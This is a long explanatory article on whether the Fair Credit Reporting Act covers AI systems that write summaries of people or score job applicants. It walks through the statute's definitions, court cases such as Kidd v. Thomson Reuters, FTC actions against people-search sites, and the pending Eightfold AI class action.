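# Should AI systems that summarize people be regulated like consumer reporting agencies?

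## Background checks, AI summaries and the law of 1970

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is the United States federal law on credit reports, background checks and similar reports about people. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate private businesses that collect information on individuals and sell it to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. Under the statute, such a business is a consumer reporting agency (reporting agency for short), and its product is a consumer report. AI systems now produce text that looks much like a consumer report. Anyone can type a name into a chatbot or a search page and get a paragraph on who the person is, what they do for a living and what trouble they have been in. The same hiring manager who orders background checks may also see this kind of text, called a person summary here.

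### Two documents about one applicant

Suppose Thomas Keller has applied to run the night shift at a warehouse in Columbus, Ohio. The hiring manager has two documents about him.

One is a four-page commercial background report. It begins with his full name, date of birth and three past addresses, followed by the dates of his last two jobs. It also shows a clean driving record and one criminal entry, a 2019 misdemeanor theft conviction, with the county court, case number and sentence.

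The other is a fluent paragraph that an AI system wrote in answer to the question "who is Thomas Keller from Columbus?" It describes Keller as a logistics supervisor with about ten years of experience who coaches a youth soccer team and pleaded guilty to theft in 2019. Links to a networking profile and a local news page follow.

The theft conviction could be equally wrong in the report and the AI answer. With the report, the manager can call the county clerk and quote the case number. She needed Keller's written permission to order it, and if the theft entry makes her inclined to reject him, she must send him a copy first. That gives him a chance to point out that the Thomas Keller in the court file is someone else. With the AI answer, she can click the links, ask a follow-up question, or move on to the next candidate. If the answer is not a consumer report, the FCRA does not require her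 to ask him beforehand or tell him afterwards, and he may never find out why he was not called.

### How a background report comes about

To order a background check, an employer chooses the searches it wants and sends the screening company identifiers from the application, typically a full name, date of birth and address. According to the screening industry's trade body, PBSA (2024), searches can cover nationwide criminal history, professional credentials, education, motor vehicle records, sex offender registries and more. The screening company combines the results into one report, generally within 48 hours.

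The companies can work that quickly partly because they already hold much of the data. *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers*, by the advocacy group Upturn, describes thousands of screening companies with private databases. They generally buy records in bulk, often through intermediaries, from police forces, state courts and prison systems, or scrape them from public websites. When an order comes in, the company uses matching criteria to decide which records belong to the applicant.

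A real case gives a better idea of matching than any general description. Circuit Judge Kobes (2026), in *Austin Stuart Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau*, recounted how a seasonal worker for the parks district in Fargo, North Dakota, applied for a full-time job there. The district ordered a check from Advantage, a reporting agency. An Advantage employee entered Austin Fraase's first name, last name and date of birth into the state courts' website. Up came a speeding ticket, 24 miles per hour over the limit, which belonged to his twin brother Aaron. A municipal court had grouped the twins under one "case jacket", with Austin as an alias of Aaron, and so the employee put the ticket in Austin's report. The motor vehicle section of the same report showed a clean record. The district ordered a second check, and the ticket turned up again. (Fraase got the job anyway. He sued Advantage and lost,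 because the court found its procedures reasonable.)

Longer chains are common in tenant screening. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes how RentGrow, which sells reports to landlords, compiled them. RentGrow started with the rental application and a credit report, then bought past addresses and missing middle names from a LexisNexis database. It sent everything to outside vendors, which used these details to search for criminal and eviction records and match them to the applicant. RentGrow then assembled the results into a report with a verdict on whether the applicant met the landlord's criteria. The department alleges that in many cases the match would have been impossible without the purchased address history, because the court record had so few identifiers.

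Even a report's layout can introduce an error. According to the department, RentGrow frequently listed one conviction several times, which made applicants' records look longer than they were. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced that the company will pay $2.25 million to settle the case.

### How a person summary comes about

An AI system with web access turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question. The model then generates the answer one word or piece of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text so far. The links under the answer normally lead to pages from the search.

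This process does not have to include a separate matching step. In a background check, a person or a program is supposed to compare identifiers before a record goes into the report. Someone asking a chatbot about Thomas Keller usually supplies a name and perhaps a city. If pages about two Thomas Kellers both rank well, passages about both men end up in the model's input. A good model will often keep them apart, since a dentist in Ohio is probably not the man who, according to a Texas paper, went to prison that same year. But it has to infer this from context, and a news story may well omit the date of birth.

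A model can also answer from its training alone, without searching. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. In the process, the parameters come to encode a lot about people who appear in many documents, but little or nothing about a warehouse supervisor. Asked about him, the model may decline to answer, which is called abstention, or it may generate a biography typical of people with such names and jobs. A false statement in that biography may be true of nobody and come from no source. This is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. The Fraase report was also wrong, but it was based on a court page that someone could look up.

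The two methods of production can also merge. A deployer, the company that puts an AI system in front of users, can connect a model to résumés or purchased court records and sell the output to employers. Reporting agencies already run the data they receive through proprietary algorithms. Cristina Pullen, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, warns that AI used in credit reporting could invent missed payments or link the accounts of people with similar names, but she gives no examples of either happening.

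### Why Congress passed the law

Reports on people contained invented facts before computers existed. Retail Credit Co., the first major American reporting agency, started in 1899 and later became Equifax. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a history and guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, investigators in this industry asked neighbors about people's drinking, their sexual orientation and whether couples lived together unmarried, and some investigators made up negative information.

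The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposed rule *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024) recounts what Congress learned in its hearings about the consumer reporting business of the 1960s. Members of a single trade association held credit files on more than 110 million people and issued over 97 million reports in 1967. Many agencies forbade their customers to tell a rejected applicant that a report was the reason, or which agency had written it. People who found out anyway could not always see their files or dispute them. The agencies often disclaimed the accuracy of their reports and said they merely passed information along. Confidentiality was also poor. A journalist who invented a company and pretended to be offering credit asked 20 agencies for a report each and got 10.

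Senator William Proxmire, the law's main sponsor, expected the threat to privacy to grow with "computer- and data-transmission techniques". Congress still allowed the agencies to compile files on people who had never asked for one, but in return it gave the agencies duties to those people. In its findings, at the start of the statute, Congress called the agencies' role "vital" and their responsibilities "grave". The law's stated purpose is to meet the needs of commerce in a way that is fair to the person, with regard to confidentiality, accuracy, relevance and proper use.

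The law took effect in April 1971, and Congress has amended it many times. In 1996 Congress put obligations on the businesses that supply information to the agencies, in 2003 it gave consumers free annual credit reports, and in 2010 it gave most of the rule-writing to the newly created CFPB.

### Four roles and the path of one report

The FCRA gives different duties to different parties. The consumer is the person the report is about. A furnisher, such as a lender or a court-record vendor, supplies information. The reporting agency assembles or evaluates that information and sells a report. The report user, such as an employer or landlord, obtains the report and acts on it. In Fargo, Austin Fraase was the consumer, Advantage was the reporting agency and the parks district was the report user. The state courts' website took the place of a furnisher.

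The roles fit a chatbot less easily. The publisher of a local news page did not send its story to an AI company for use in hiring decisions. The person who types in a name may be an employer or a curious neighbor, and the system often cannot distinguish between them.

The FTC's guidance to employers describes the steps for using a consumer report in hiring. The employer must first tell the applicant, in a stand-alone written notice, that it might use a report, and get written permission. Before the reporting agency delivers the report, the employer must certify to the agency that it has done this, that it will comply with the FCRA, and that it will not discriminate or otherwise misuse the information. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, or taking any other "adverse action" under the statute, the employer must send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their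 rights. Afterward, it must give the applicant another notice with the agency's name and contact details, a statement that the agency did not make the decision, and an explanation of the right to dispute the report and to get another free copy within 60 days.

The order of these steps matters because a copy that arrives after the decision is of little use to an applicant whose report contains somebody else's conviction. *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit, new in November 2026, in which an applicant alleges that the company had made its decision before he knew it was coming.

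These are the main duties along this path, with section numbers from the FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* and its guidance to employers.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose (section 604) | Agency and user | The agency may supply a report, and the user may obtain one, only for a reason on the statute's list. |
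| Accuracy (section 607) | Agency | It must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". |
| Access (section 609) | Agency | On request, it must show people what is in their file and where the information came from. |
| Dispute (section 611) | Agency | When someone challenges an item, it must reinvestigate, and correct or delete the item where appropriate. |
| Notice of adverse action (section 615) | User | It must tell the person that a report contributed to the decision and which agency supplied it. |

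### Who enforces it

The U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* section treats a violation of the FCRA as an unfair or deceptive practice, which brings it within the FTC's ordinary powers. For knowing violations that form a pattern, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which the text of the statute caps at $2,500 per violation. States can sue for an injunction, for their residents' damages, or for up to $1,000 per willful or negligent violation. They can't do so while a federal case against the same defendant over the same violations is pending. Individuals can also sue, as Fraase did, if an agency willfully or negligently failed to follow reasonable procedures.

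The CFPB also has enforcement powers but now rarely uses them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on December 1, 2026 that the bureau had started one enforcement case since it adopted new priorities in 2025 and 2026, compared with between 8 and 56 a year historically. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* also reports that the bureau's staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026. Any FCRA case brought against an AI company soon is more likely to come from the FTC, a state attorney general or the person summarized than from the CFPB.

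### Three questions

Arguments about AI and the FCRA tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the law covers these systems now depends on the wording of its definitions and on what each product does. It could cover a company's tool that profiles job applicants for employers but not the same company's chatbot for the general public.

*Should the law cover them?* The answer depends on all the duties the law would impose, and some of them would suit a chatbot poorly. Applied literally, the permissible-purpose rule would stop people from asking about a new neighbor out of curiosity. Someone can think that Keller deserves notice and a chance to reply and still not want that restriction.

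*Is the accuracy standard useful where the law does not apply?* A deployer can ask what reasonable procedures would look like for its own system, whether or not a court could require them. Someone who answers no to the other two questions may still answer yes to this one.

The CFPB's 2024 proposed rule shows how easily the question of whether the FCRA covers a company gets confused with whether it should. The bureau thought the FCRA should cover data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and tried to bring them under it by interpreting the law's existing definitions. Under the proposal, a company that sold people's credit histories or income data would generally have been a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer wanted the data for. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, as EPIC records. That left open whether data brokers should be covered, and whether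 a given company is covered still depends on the wording of the statute.

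## When a description of a person is legally a consumer report

Whether the FCRA covers an AI-written paragraph about Thomas Keller depends on how 15 U.S.C. 1681a defines a consumer report, in subsection (d), and a consumer reporting agency, in subsection (f).

### Two definitions that depend on each other

Under subsection (f), a company is a reporting agency if it

- operates for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative,
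- regularly assembles or evaluates credit or other information about people, whether as its whole business or only "in part",
- does so "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties", and
- uses some means of interstate commerce, as any website does.

Under subsection (d), a consumer report is a written, oral or other communication of information by a reporting agency. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must also be "used or expected to be used or collected in whole or in part" as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, employment, or another purpose the statute lists. Employment includes promotion, reassignment and retention.

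These definitions are circular. Only a reporting agency can issue a consumer report, and a company is a reporting agency only if it assembles information in order to supply consumer reports. Starting with how the information is used resolves this. Without the words "by a consumer reporting agency", subsection (d) describes information about a person that somebody uses, or that the seller expects somebody to use, to decide what that person is eligible for. A company that regularly gathers and sells information for such decisions is a reporting agency. Another company can sell the same information for a different purpose without being covered by the law.

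Purpose and expected use decide most disputed cases, but they can conflict. Subsection (d) mentions actual use, which the seller may know nothing about, while subsection (f) depends on the seller's purpose. If an employer uses a description that its seller never meant for employers, the outcome depends on which subsection gets more weight.

### The other elements

The subject matter of a description rarely keeps it from being a consumer report. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* in *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015) cites several decisions that read the seven factors broadly. Courts have counted a tenant's past addresses, a man's former employers and a label of "high risk". One court thought that even having a valid driver's license might describe someone's mode of living. A paragraph that covers Keller's job, his soccer team and a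 guilty plea easily falls within the seven factors.

The fee requirement is easy to apply to a business that sells reports, but harder to apply to AI products. A chatbot subscriber pays for help with everything from recipes to tax questions, and on a free search page only the advertisers pay. The definition does not specify who has to pay, or for what, so a lawyer could argue either side. The words "regularly" and "in part" are less of an obstacle to treating an AI company as a reporting agency, because a company can qualify even if reports on people are a small share of its business, as long as it supplies them routinely.

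It can be unclear whether a company or its customer is doing the "assembling or evaluating." *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes a disagreement between the FTC and the CFPB on this point. FTC staff had long held that a company is not a reporting agency if it sells software that users run to compile and de-duplicate consumer report information, because the seller itself assembles nothing. The CFPB objected in a footnote to a November 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores, saying that a software provider could be a reporting agency if "the software itself assembles or evaluates" information about a worker. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025.

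A chatbot with web access selects the pages and writes the summary, so its deployer would have trouble arguing that it only makes a tool. That argument is stronger for a developer that licenses a model to another business when that business supplies the documents.

### Reference searches on LinkedIn

Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn. The company interviewed her, told her she would get the job, and then called again to say it had changed its mind. The general manager said the company had checked some references, but Sweet had not provided any. She came to suspect that it had used Reference Search, a LinkedIn feature for paying subscribers.

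LinkedIn's Reference Search showed a member's name and employers, followed by people in the searcher's network who might have worked at one of those employers at the same time as the member. LinkedIn advertised the feature to employers as a way to "get the real story on any candidate". It did not tell members when someone ran a search on them. Sweet and three other job seekers sued under the FCRA, and the court dismissed their claims for four reasons.

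One reason was that the employment histories came from the members themselves. The statute exempts a report that contains only "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report, and the court held that the histories qualified. This seems a stretch, since a member's years at a hotel are an experience between her and the hotel, not between her and LinkedIn. FTC staff had once told a bank that what loan applicants disclosed about their dealings with other companies was not the bank's own experience. The court distinguished the bank's situation on the ground that people give LinkedIn their job histories so that LinkedIn will share them, while loan applicants don't give a bank information for that purpose.

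The court also doubted that LinkedIn acted as a reporting agency when it published the histories, because it was carrying out its members' wish to share information. The list of possible references did not bear on Sweet's character or mode of living, because it contained people from the searcher's network and nothing in the results indicated that Sweet had ever met them.

Finally, the plaintiffs had not shown that LinkedIn expected employers to judge applicants by the search results. LinkedIn marketed the results as a way to find people who could give an opinion of an applicant. The court did not think that a company's telephone directory became a consumer report just because an employer could use it to find an applicant's colleagues.

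Most of this reasoning would not help the deployer of a system that writes about Keller. He did not give the local paper the story of his guilty plea so that an AI company could pass it on. The system's paragraph is also about him, whereas the list in Sweet's case was about other people. The comparison with a directory fits a page of search links quite well, because the employer still has to open the links and read them, but it fits a finished paragraph badly, because the paragraph itself can put an employer off. The deployer could still rely on the court's attention to marketing, which became central to a more important case.

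### An investigation database and the need for intent

In November 2014, Lindsey Kidd was the top candidate for a job as an immunization program consultant at Georgia's public health department. With her permission, the department ran a background check using CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters platform that compiles court records, vehicle records, professional licenses, property deals and aliases into summary reports. The report on Kidd showed a conviction for theft, though she had never been convicted of theft. She could not get the mistake corrected in time, and the department did not hire her.

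Kidd's case seems a clear example of the harm Congress had in mind in 1970. But in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled against Kidd. It held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency, so the accuracy duty did not apply to it.

The court focused on the words "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports". It reasoned that "purpose" in ordinary legal usage means a specific intent, so the company must intend its information to serve as a consumer report. Kidd argued that it was enough for Thomson Reuters to intend to sell a report on a person, if that report turned out to meet the definition in subsection (d). The choice between these readings decides the case, because Thomson Reuters meant to sell the report and the department used it for hiring.

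Two other appeals courts had reached similar conclusions. In a Ninth Circuit case, lenders turned down a couple's refinancing application after Fannie Mae's software wrongly reported a recent foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it provided the software to help lenders sell loans to it. The Seventh Circuit reached the same conclusion about a hospital company whose computers, full of patient data, had been stolen, because the company had collected the data to get paid by insurers and government agencies.

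Kidd warned that companies would now sell reports to anyone and protect themselves with a disclaimer. The Second Circuit replied that a disclaimer alone would not be enough, because a court must consider all of the company's conduct. If a company knew of substantial use for hiring or lending and did not take adequate measures against it, or did not adequately monitor how customers used its information, a jury could infer that the company intended to provide consumer reports.

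Thomson Reuters had done a good deal more than post a disclaimer:

- It marketed CLEAR only for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity verification, and trained its sales staff accordingly.
- New customers had to state how they would use the platform. Employees reviewed the answers and could send doubtful ones to a committee.
- Customers signed a contract that ruled out FCRA purposes and reaffirmed it every two years.
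- Before each search, the user had to confirm that the reason was an approved one.
- A compliance office investigated reports of misuse.

Customers ran 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016, and Thomson Reuters learned of 46 that were allegedly for an FCRA purpose, or about one in three million. It cleared 12, made the users behind 24 renew their promises, and closed the accounts behind the other 10.

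The figure of 46 impressed the court, but it includes only reported cases. The real number could be much higher, because an employer that breaks its contract with Thomson Reuters has little reason to report itself, and an applicant who gets no notice under the FCRA may never hear of CLEAR. However, Kidd did not dispute the company's account of its controls, and the court decided the case on that record.

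### People-search websites

People-search sites, which sell public profiles of named individuals, are the closest earlier equivalent of AI summaries of people. Many carry a notice that customers must not use the profiles to screen employees or tenants, but the FTC has still treated several of the sites as consumer reporting agencies.

The FTC's first case over internet and social media data in hiring was against Spokeo. According to the *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on the FTC's behalf, Spokeo merged data from "hundreds of online and offline sources" into what it advertised as "coherent people profiles". A profile could include a person's address, marital status, hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photos, along with graphics about their "economic health". Customers bought subscriptions, or high-volume access through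 a software interface.

From 2008 on, Spokeo looked for customers in hiring. It had a tab for recruiters at the top of its home page, with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". It offered human resources departments special subscription plans and bought thousands of search-ad keywords, including terms for employment background checks and applicant screening. In 2010 it changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that nobody could use its information for purposes that the FCRA covers.

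The department said the new terms did not help because recruiters who had signed up through the human resources page still had access, and Spokeo neither revoked it nor otherwise made sure that they had stopped screening candidates. The FTC announced that Spokeo would pay $800,000, without admitting a violation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters Into Consent Order with Spokeo Over Fair Credit Reporting Act* reports that the company's founder, Harrison Tang, responded that Spokeo had never intended to operate as a reporting agency. An FTC spokeswoman, asked about companies that say this in writing, told Dark Reading in *FTC Sets Consumer Data Collection Limits* that such a declaration "does not exempt them from the FCRA".

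In 2014 the FTC made the same argument against Instant Checkmate, which let its users search public records for anyone's addresses, arrests, marriages and divorces. The company had invited landlords to "check out tenants before they rent" and recommended its checks for jobs that involve "a position of trust". The FTC concluded that the company expected customers to use the reports for housing and employment decisions, and Instant Checkmate paid $525,000.

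Nine years later the FTC brought another case against Instant Checkmate, this time together with a related site, TruthFinder. Both sites had disclaimers, but the FTC alleged that they also paid for search ads on phrases such as "pre-employment screening" and "best background check for landlords". A company that advertises on the second phrase should expect landlords to become customers. The two sites and their affiliates agreed to pay $5.8 million and to set up a program that regularly checks how far each company is operating as a reporting agency.

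All three cases settled, so they show how the FTC reads the law, but no judge ruled on that reading. Two court decisions that the CFPB cites give it some support. In 2005, a federal court in California held that the data broker ChoicePoint "should have expected" FCRA uses of its information even though its contracts barred them. In 2020, after the Ninth Circuit had adopted the intent requirement, a court in the same district found the government's allegations about expected use sufficient in a case against MyLife.com, another people-search site.

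The FTC cases are easier to reconcile with *Kidd* than they may seem. Spokeo and Thomson Reuters both told customers not to use their products for hiring. But Spokeo had spent two years telling recruiters the opposite and then let them remain customers, while Thomson Reuters screened its customers and closed accounts.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies have written similar restrictions into their terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (effective January 1, 2026) apply to ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. Users may not use output about a person for "any purpose that could have a legal or material impact" on them, such as decisions about credit, education, employment, housing or insurance. A hiring manager who looks Keller up in ChatGPT and rejects him because of the answer has therefore broken her agreement with OpenAI, but Keller isn't a party to that agreement.

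OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) sets a narrower rule than the terms of use, prohibiting "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". Those areas include housing, employment, credit and insurance. A manager who reads the answer and decides for herself would probably comply with this rule but violate the terms of use. Businesses and developers have a separate contract with OpenAI, so the ban in the terms for individuals does not automatically apply to a company that builds a recruiting product on OpenAI's models.

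An earlier Anthropic policy prohibited automated decisions about "the employability of individuals" and about eligibility for housing. Anthropic now allows such uses under conditions. Its *Usage Policy* sets "High-risk Use Case Requirements" for uses that "pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals". According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary of the version in force since November 12, 2026, these include AI recommendations on credit, insurance, housing and employment. Customers must have a qualified human review these recommendations and must disclose that they use AI.

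A company's flat ban on employment uses is evidence that it does not intend its output to serve as a consumer report. A company that allows those uses on certain conditions, such as human review, will find it harder to deny that it expects them. It may still not be the reporting agency, because the business that builds a product on the model and sells it to employers is a more obvious candidate.

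It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the ban in OpenAI's terms. The ban is backed by much weaker controls than those on CLEAR. Someone who opens an account must be at least 13 and give accurate information, but the terms do not require them to state why they want to know about a person, let alone confirm the reason before every question. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend users who break the rules, and Anthropic describes a team that monitors for violations. But the history of a chatbot for the general public gives far less cause for suspicion than Spokeo's. People use the chatbot for thousands of things, and if the company has never advertised it for screening, a court has little basis for inferring that screening was its purpose.

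Chat logs could change this. Thomson Reuters mostly had to take its customers' word for why they were searching, but people tell a chatbot much more. A manager who pastes in two résumés and asks which applicant has a criminal past has revealed her purpose. If a deployer's records showed many such conversations and the system kept answering, the deployer would be close to the situation in which the Second Circuit said a jury could infer intent.

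### The proposal to widen "expected to be used"

The data-broker rule that the CFPB proposed in December 2024 would have made intent much less important. Apart from its provision on financial data, the rule would have reinterpreted the phrase "used or expected to be used" in subsection (d) in two ways.

The most far-reaching change concerned the word "used". The CFPB argued that it must mean something different from "expected to be used", or Congress would not have written both. A communication would therefore be a consumer report if any recipient used the information to decide about someone's eligibility, whatever the seller had expected or done to prevent this. The bureau gave the example of a company that collects people's travel preferences and sells them for marketing. If the buyer used them to decide who gets credit, the seller would have supplied a consumer report and would be a reporting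 agency, provided the other elements were met. The same would apply if the buyer passed the information on and a later recipient used it this way.

FTC staff had taken the milder position that a report does not become a consumer report because of uses beyond the supplier's control, if the supplier took reasonable steps to prevent them and could not reasonably have anticipated them. Under the CFPB's reading, Kidd would have had a strong case, and OpenAI's ban would not have mattered once the manager in Columbus rejected Keller because of a chatbot answer.

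The bureau wanted to stop sellers from profiting by not asking what their customers do with the information. But under its reading, a company could have become a reporting agency because of what a customer did after receiving a report. By then, the company would already have missed a required step, because a reporting agency must make users identify themselves and certify their purpose before it supplies a report.

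The other, less radical change would count information as "expected to be used" for an eligibility decision if the seller expected that use or *should* have expected it. To judge what a seller should expect, the bureau pointed to factors from earlier enforcement actions and guidance, such as whether the company screens its users, advertises only for other purposes, and audits what customers do. Much the same facts decided *Kidd*. The Second Circuit also accepted that intent can sometimes be inferred from the foreseeable consequences of a company's actions.

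The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), which represents the credit reporting industry, called the whole proposal "contrary to law" and argued that it redefined terms against the clear text of the statute and decades of court decisions. Kuehn and colleagues, who practice in this field, also concluded that the "used" provision would have removed an intent element that courts had long recognized.

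The CFPB withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, under new leadership. It explained that much of the rule no longer matched its interpretation of the FCRA, an interpretation it was revising, and that commenters had raised serious questions about the statute's text and the bureau's authority. It promised to issue a new proposal and take comments again if it decided a rule was necessary. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's forecast, predicted no new rules from the bureau in this area, except possibly on the duties of furnishers. For now, the intent requirement still applies in the circuits that have adopted it.

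### Four AI products

None of the decisions above involved a chatbot, so applying them to AI products takes some guesswork. The table below assumes that the chatbot and the search page are for the general public, and that their deployers do not advertise them to employers, landlords or lenders.

The clearest case is an AI tool that searches for people and sells the resulting profiles to recruiters, as Spokeo did. Its best defense would be the one that worked for LinkedIn, which would require the profiles to contain only what candidates had supplied for publication. That defense fails if the tool adds news stories or court records.

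An AI summary inside an investigation database is fairly clearly not a consumer report, provided that the controls are as strict as those on CLEAR. Using a model to write the summary does not change why the company sells it. But customers might be more tempted to use a short, readable paragraph than a stack of records for a quick check on an applicant, and the company would have to watch for that.

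Only the two products for the general public are contested. A court that follows *Kidd* would probably find that neither deployer is a consumer reporting agency, mainly because of the purpose requirement. It could find otherwise if there were evidence that a deployer knew its product was widely used for screening and tolerated it.

| Element | General chatbot | AI search overview | AI people-search tool sold to recruiters | AI summary in an investigation database |
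|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, dues or cooperative basis | Met for paid plans; contested for free ones | Contested: advertisers pay, searchers do not | Clearly met | Clearly met |
| Regular practice | Probably met, since "in part" is enough | Probably met | Clearly met | Clearly met |
| Assembling or evaluating | Probably met when it searches the web; contested when the model answers from training alone | Probably met for the paragraph; doubtful for the links | Clearly met | Clearly met |
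| Purpose of supplying consumer reports to third parties | Contested; probably not met | Contested; probably not met | Clearly met | Not met with controls like CLEAR's; contested with weaker ones |
| Subject matter | Clearly met by most descriptions of a person | Clearly met by most descriptions of a person | Clearly met | Clearly met |
| Used or expected to be used for eligibility | Contested: some employers will do it whatever the terms say | Contested, for the same reason | Clearly met | Misuse happens, but the company does not expect it if its controls work |
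| Likely result under current law | Not a consumer report, unless the deployer courts or knowingly tolerates screening | Not a consumer report, with the same exception | Consumer report | Not a consumer report |

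## AI-written profiles and scores of job applicants

AI tools that profile people for recruiters are the products most likely to count as sources of consumer reports. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, an alert to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, suggests that Kistler and Bhaumik could be the first plaintiffs to argue that an AI hiring tool can violate the FCRA.

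Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal through a link whose address contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik, a project manager for more than ten years, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 to manage technical programs in "Responsible AI". She received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold.

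They do not point to a specific mistake in their data. Their grievance is that they had no chance to look for one.

### How Eightfold scores an applicant

Eightfold's software gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and sorts the applicants into a ranked list. The plaintiffs' account of the calculation, in Outten & Golden's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, comes largely from a blog post by an Eightfold engineer:

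1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's profile. It can recognize that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurance firm may do similar work.
2. The software calculates more specific features, such as the overlap in skills, the job titles the applicant is likely to hold in the future, and the resemblance to people who have done well in the same job.
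3. Another model combines these features into a prediction of the applicant's "likelihood of success". It learned from tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a position.

Eightfold advertises that its training data includes who got interviews, offers or jobs. A high score may therefore partly reflect how similar an applicant is to people employers have tended to pick, rather than how well the applicant would do the job.

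The plaintiffs allege that employers typically look only at highly ranked applicants, so a person may discard the other applications unread or never see them. The output also seems to include more than a score. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), another law firm's summary, mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". Eightfold's privacy policy, as the plaintiffs quote it, covers inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". It is hard to argue that these are not "personal characteristics" under the statute.

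### Where the data comes from

The plaintiffs can cite Eightfold's own documents for some of its data sources. Its privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles, and a data sheet mentions job boards and résumé databases. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies, but only "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet prove.

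Eightfold disputes this and told Fisher Phillips that it does not scrape social media. In HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), the company says its data is what "applicants choose to submit to our customers" and what those customers authorize under contract. It also says candidates can view their information and correct errors.

Both sides could be partly right, because a hiring tool can use data in two ways. It can look up information about Kistler and add it to her profile, or it can learn from other people's careers how to interpret the résumé she submitted. Eightfold advertises more than 1.5 billion data points, but elsewhere it calls its data "aggregated" and "anonymized", which sounds more like training material. The plaintiffs describe both uses as data that Eightfold "assembles and evaluates", but a court may well treat them differently.

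### What the plaintiffs claim

The complaint describes nearly every protection in the FCRA, but its federal claim concerns only what Eightfold should have required of employers and told them.

Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold supplied reports to PayPal, Microsoft and other customers without getting the certification that section 604 requires from employers. They also allege that the company did not inform employers of their duties or take reasonable steps to limit the reports to permitted users and purposes.

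| Protection | What the plaintiffs allege | Place in the federal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and authorization | Nobody gave them a separate notice or asked for written permission | Eightfold should have made employers certify both |
| Employer certification | Eightfold did not ask for it | Direct claim under section 604 |
| Duties toward report users | Eightfold did not inform employers of their duties or control who used the reports | Direct claim |
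| Access and dispute | They could not see or challenge the reports before the employers turned them down | Employers should have certified that they would allow it; no separate claim under sections 609 or 611 |
| Accuracy | The data is "often inaccurate" | No separate claim |

This makes the case easier to prove if Eightfold is a reporting agency. The plaintiffs do not have to show that a score was wrong or that the algorithm was biased. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit against another hiring-software company, must show bias.

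They also sue under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which has similar rules on notice, consent and certification, and under the state's unfair competition law. For a willful violation, the FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of a financial loss, and the California act provides at least $10,000. At those minimums, damages would total $100 million under the FCRA for a nationwide class of a million people, and $1 billion under the California act for 100,000 Californians.

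### Eightfold's motion to dismiss

The plaintiffs filed in Contra Costa County Superior Court, and Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California on March 2, according to AI CERTs, a training company's site. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues in the motion that it creates software that employers integrate into their own HR systems, and that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyzes applicant-provided information for an employer's internal use.

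The court had apparently not ruled by October 1, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the case as a test of the theory and reported no decision. No court is known to have decided whether a Match Score is a consumer report.

Eightfold's "internal use" defense has to rest on the claim that no outside company gives the employer information. Internal use alone does not help Eightfold much, since an employer that orders a criminal background check also uses it internally. On this view, PayPal uses a program to sort its applications, and the resulting score is PayPal's own opinion. FTC staff took a similar view of companies that sell software for compiling reports. This would be a strong defense if Eightfold's software used only the application and PayPal's own files.

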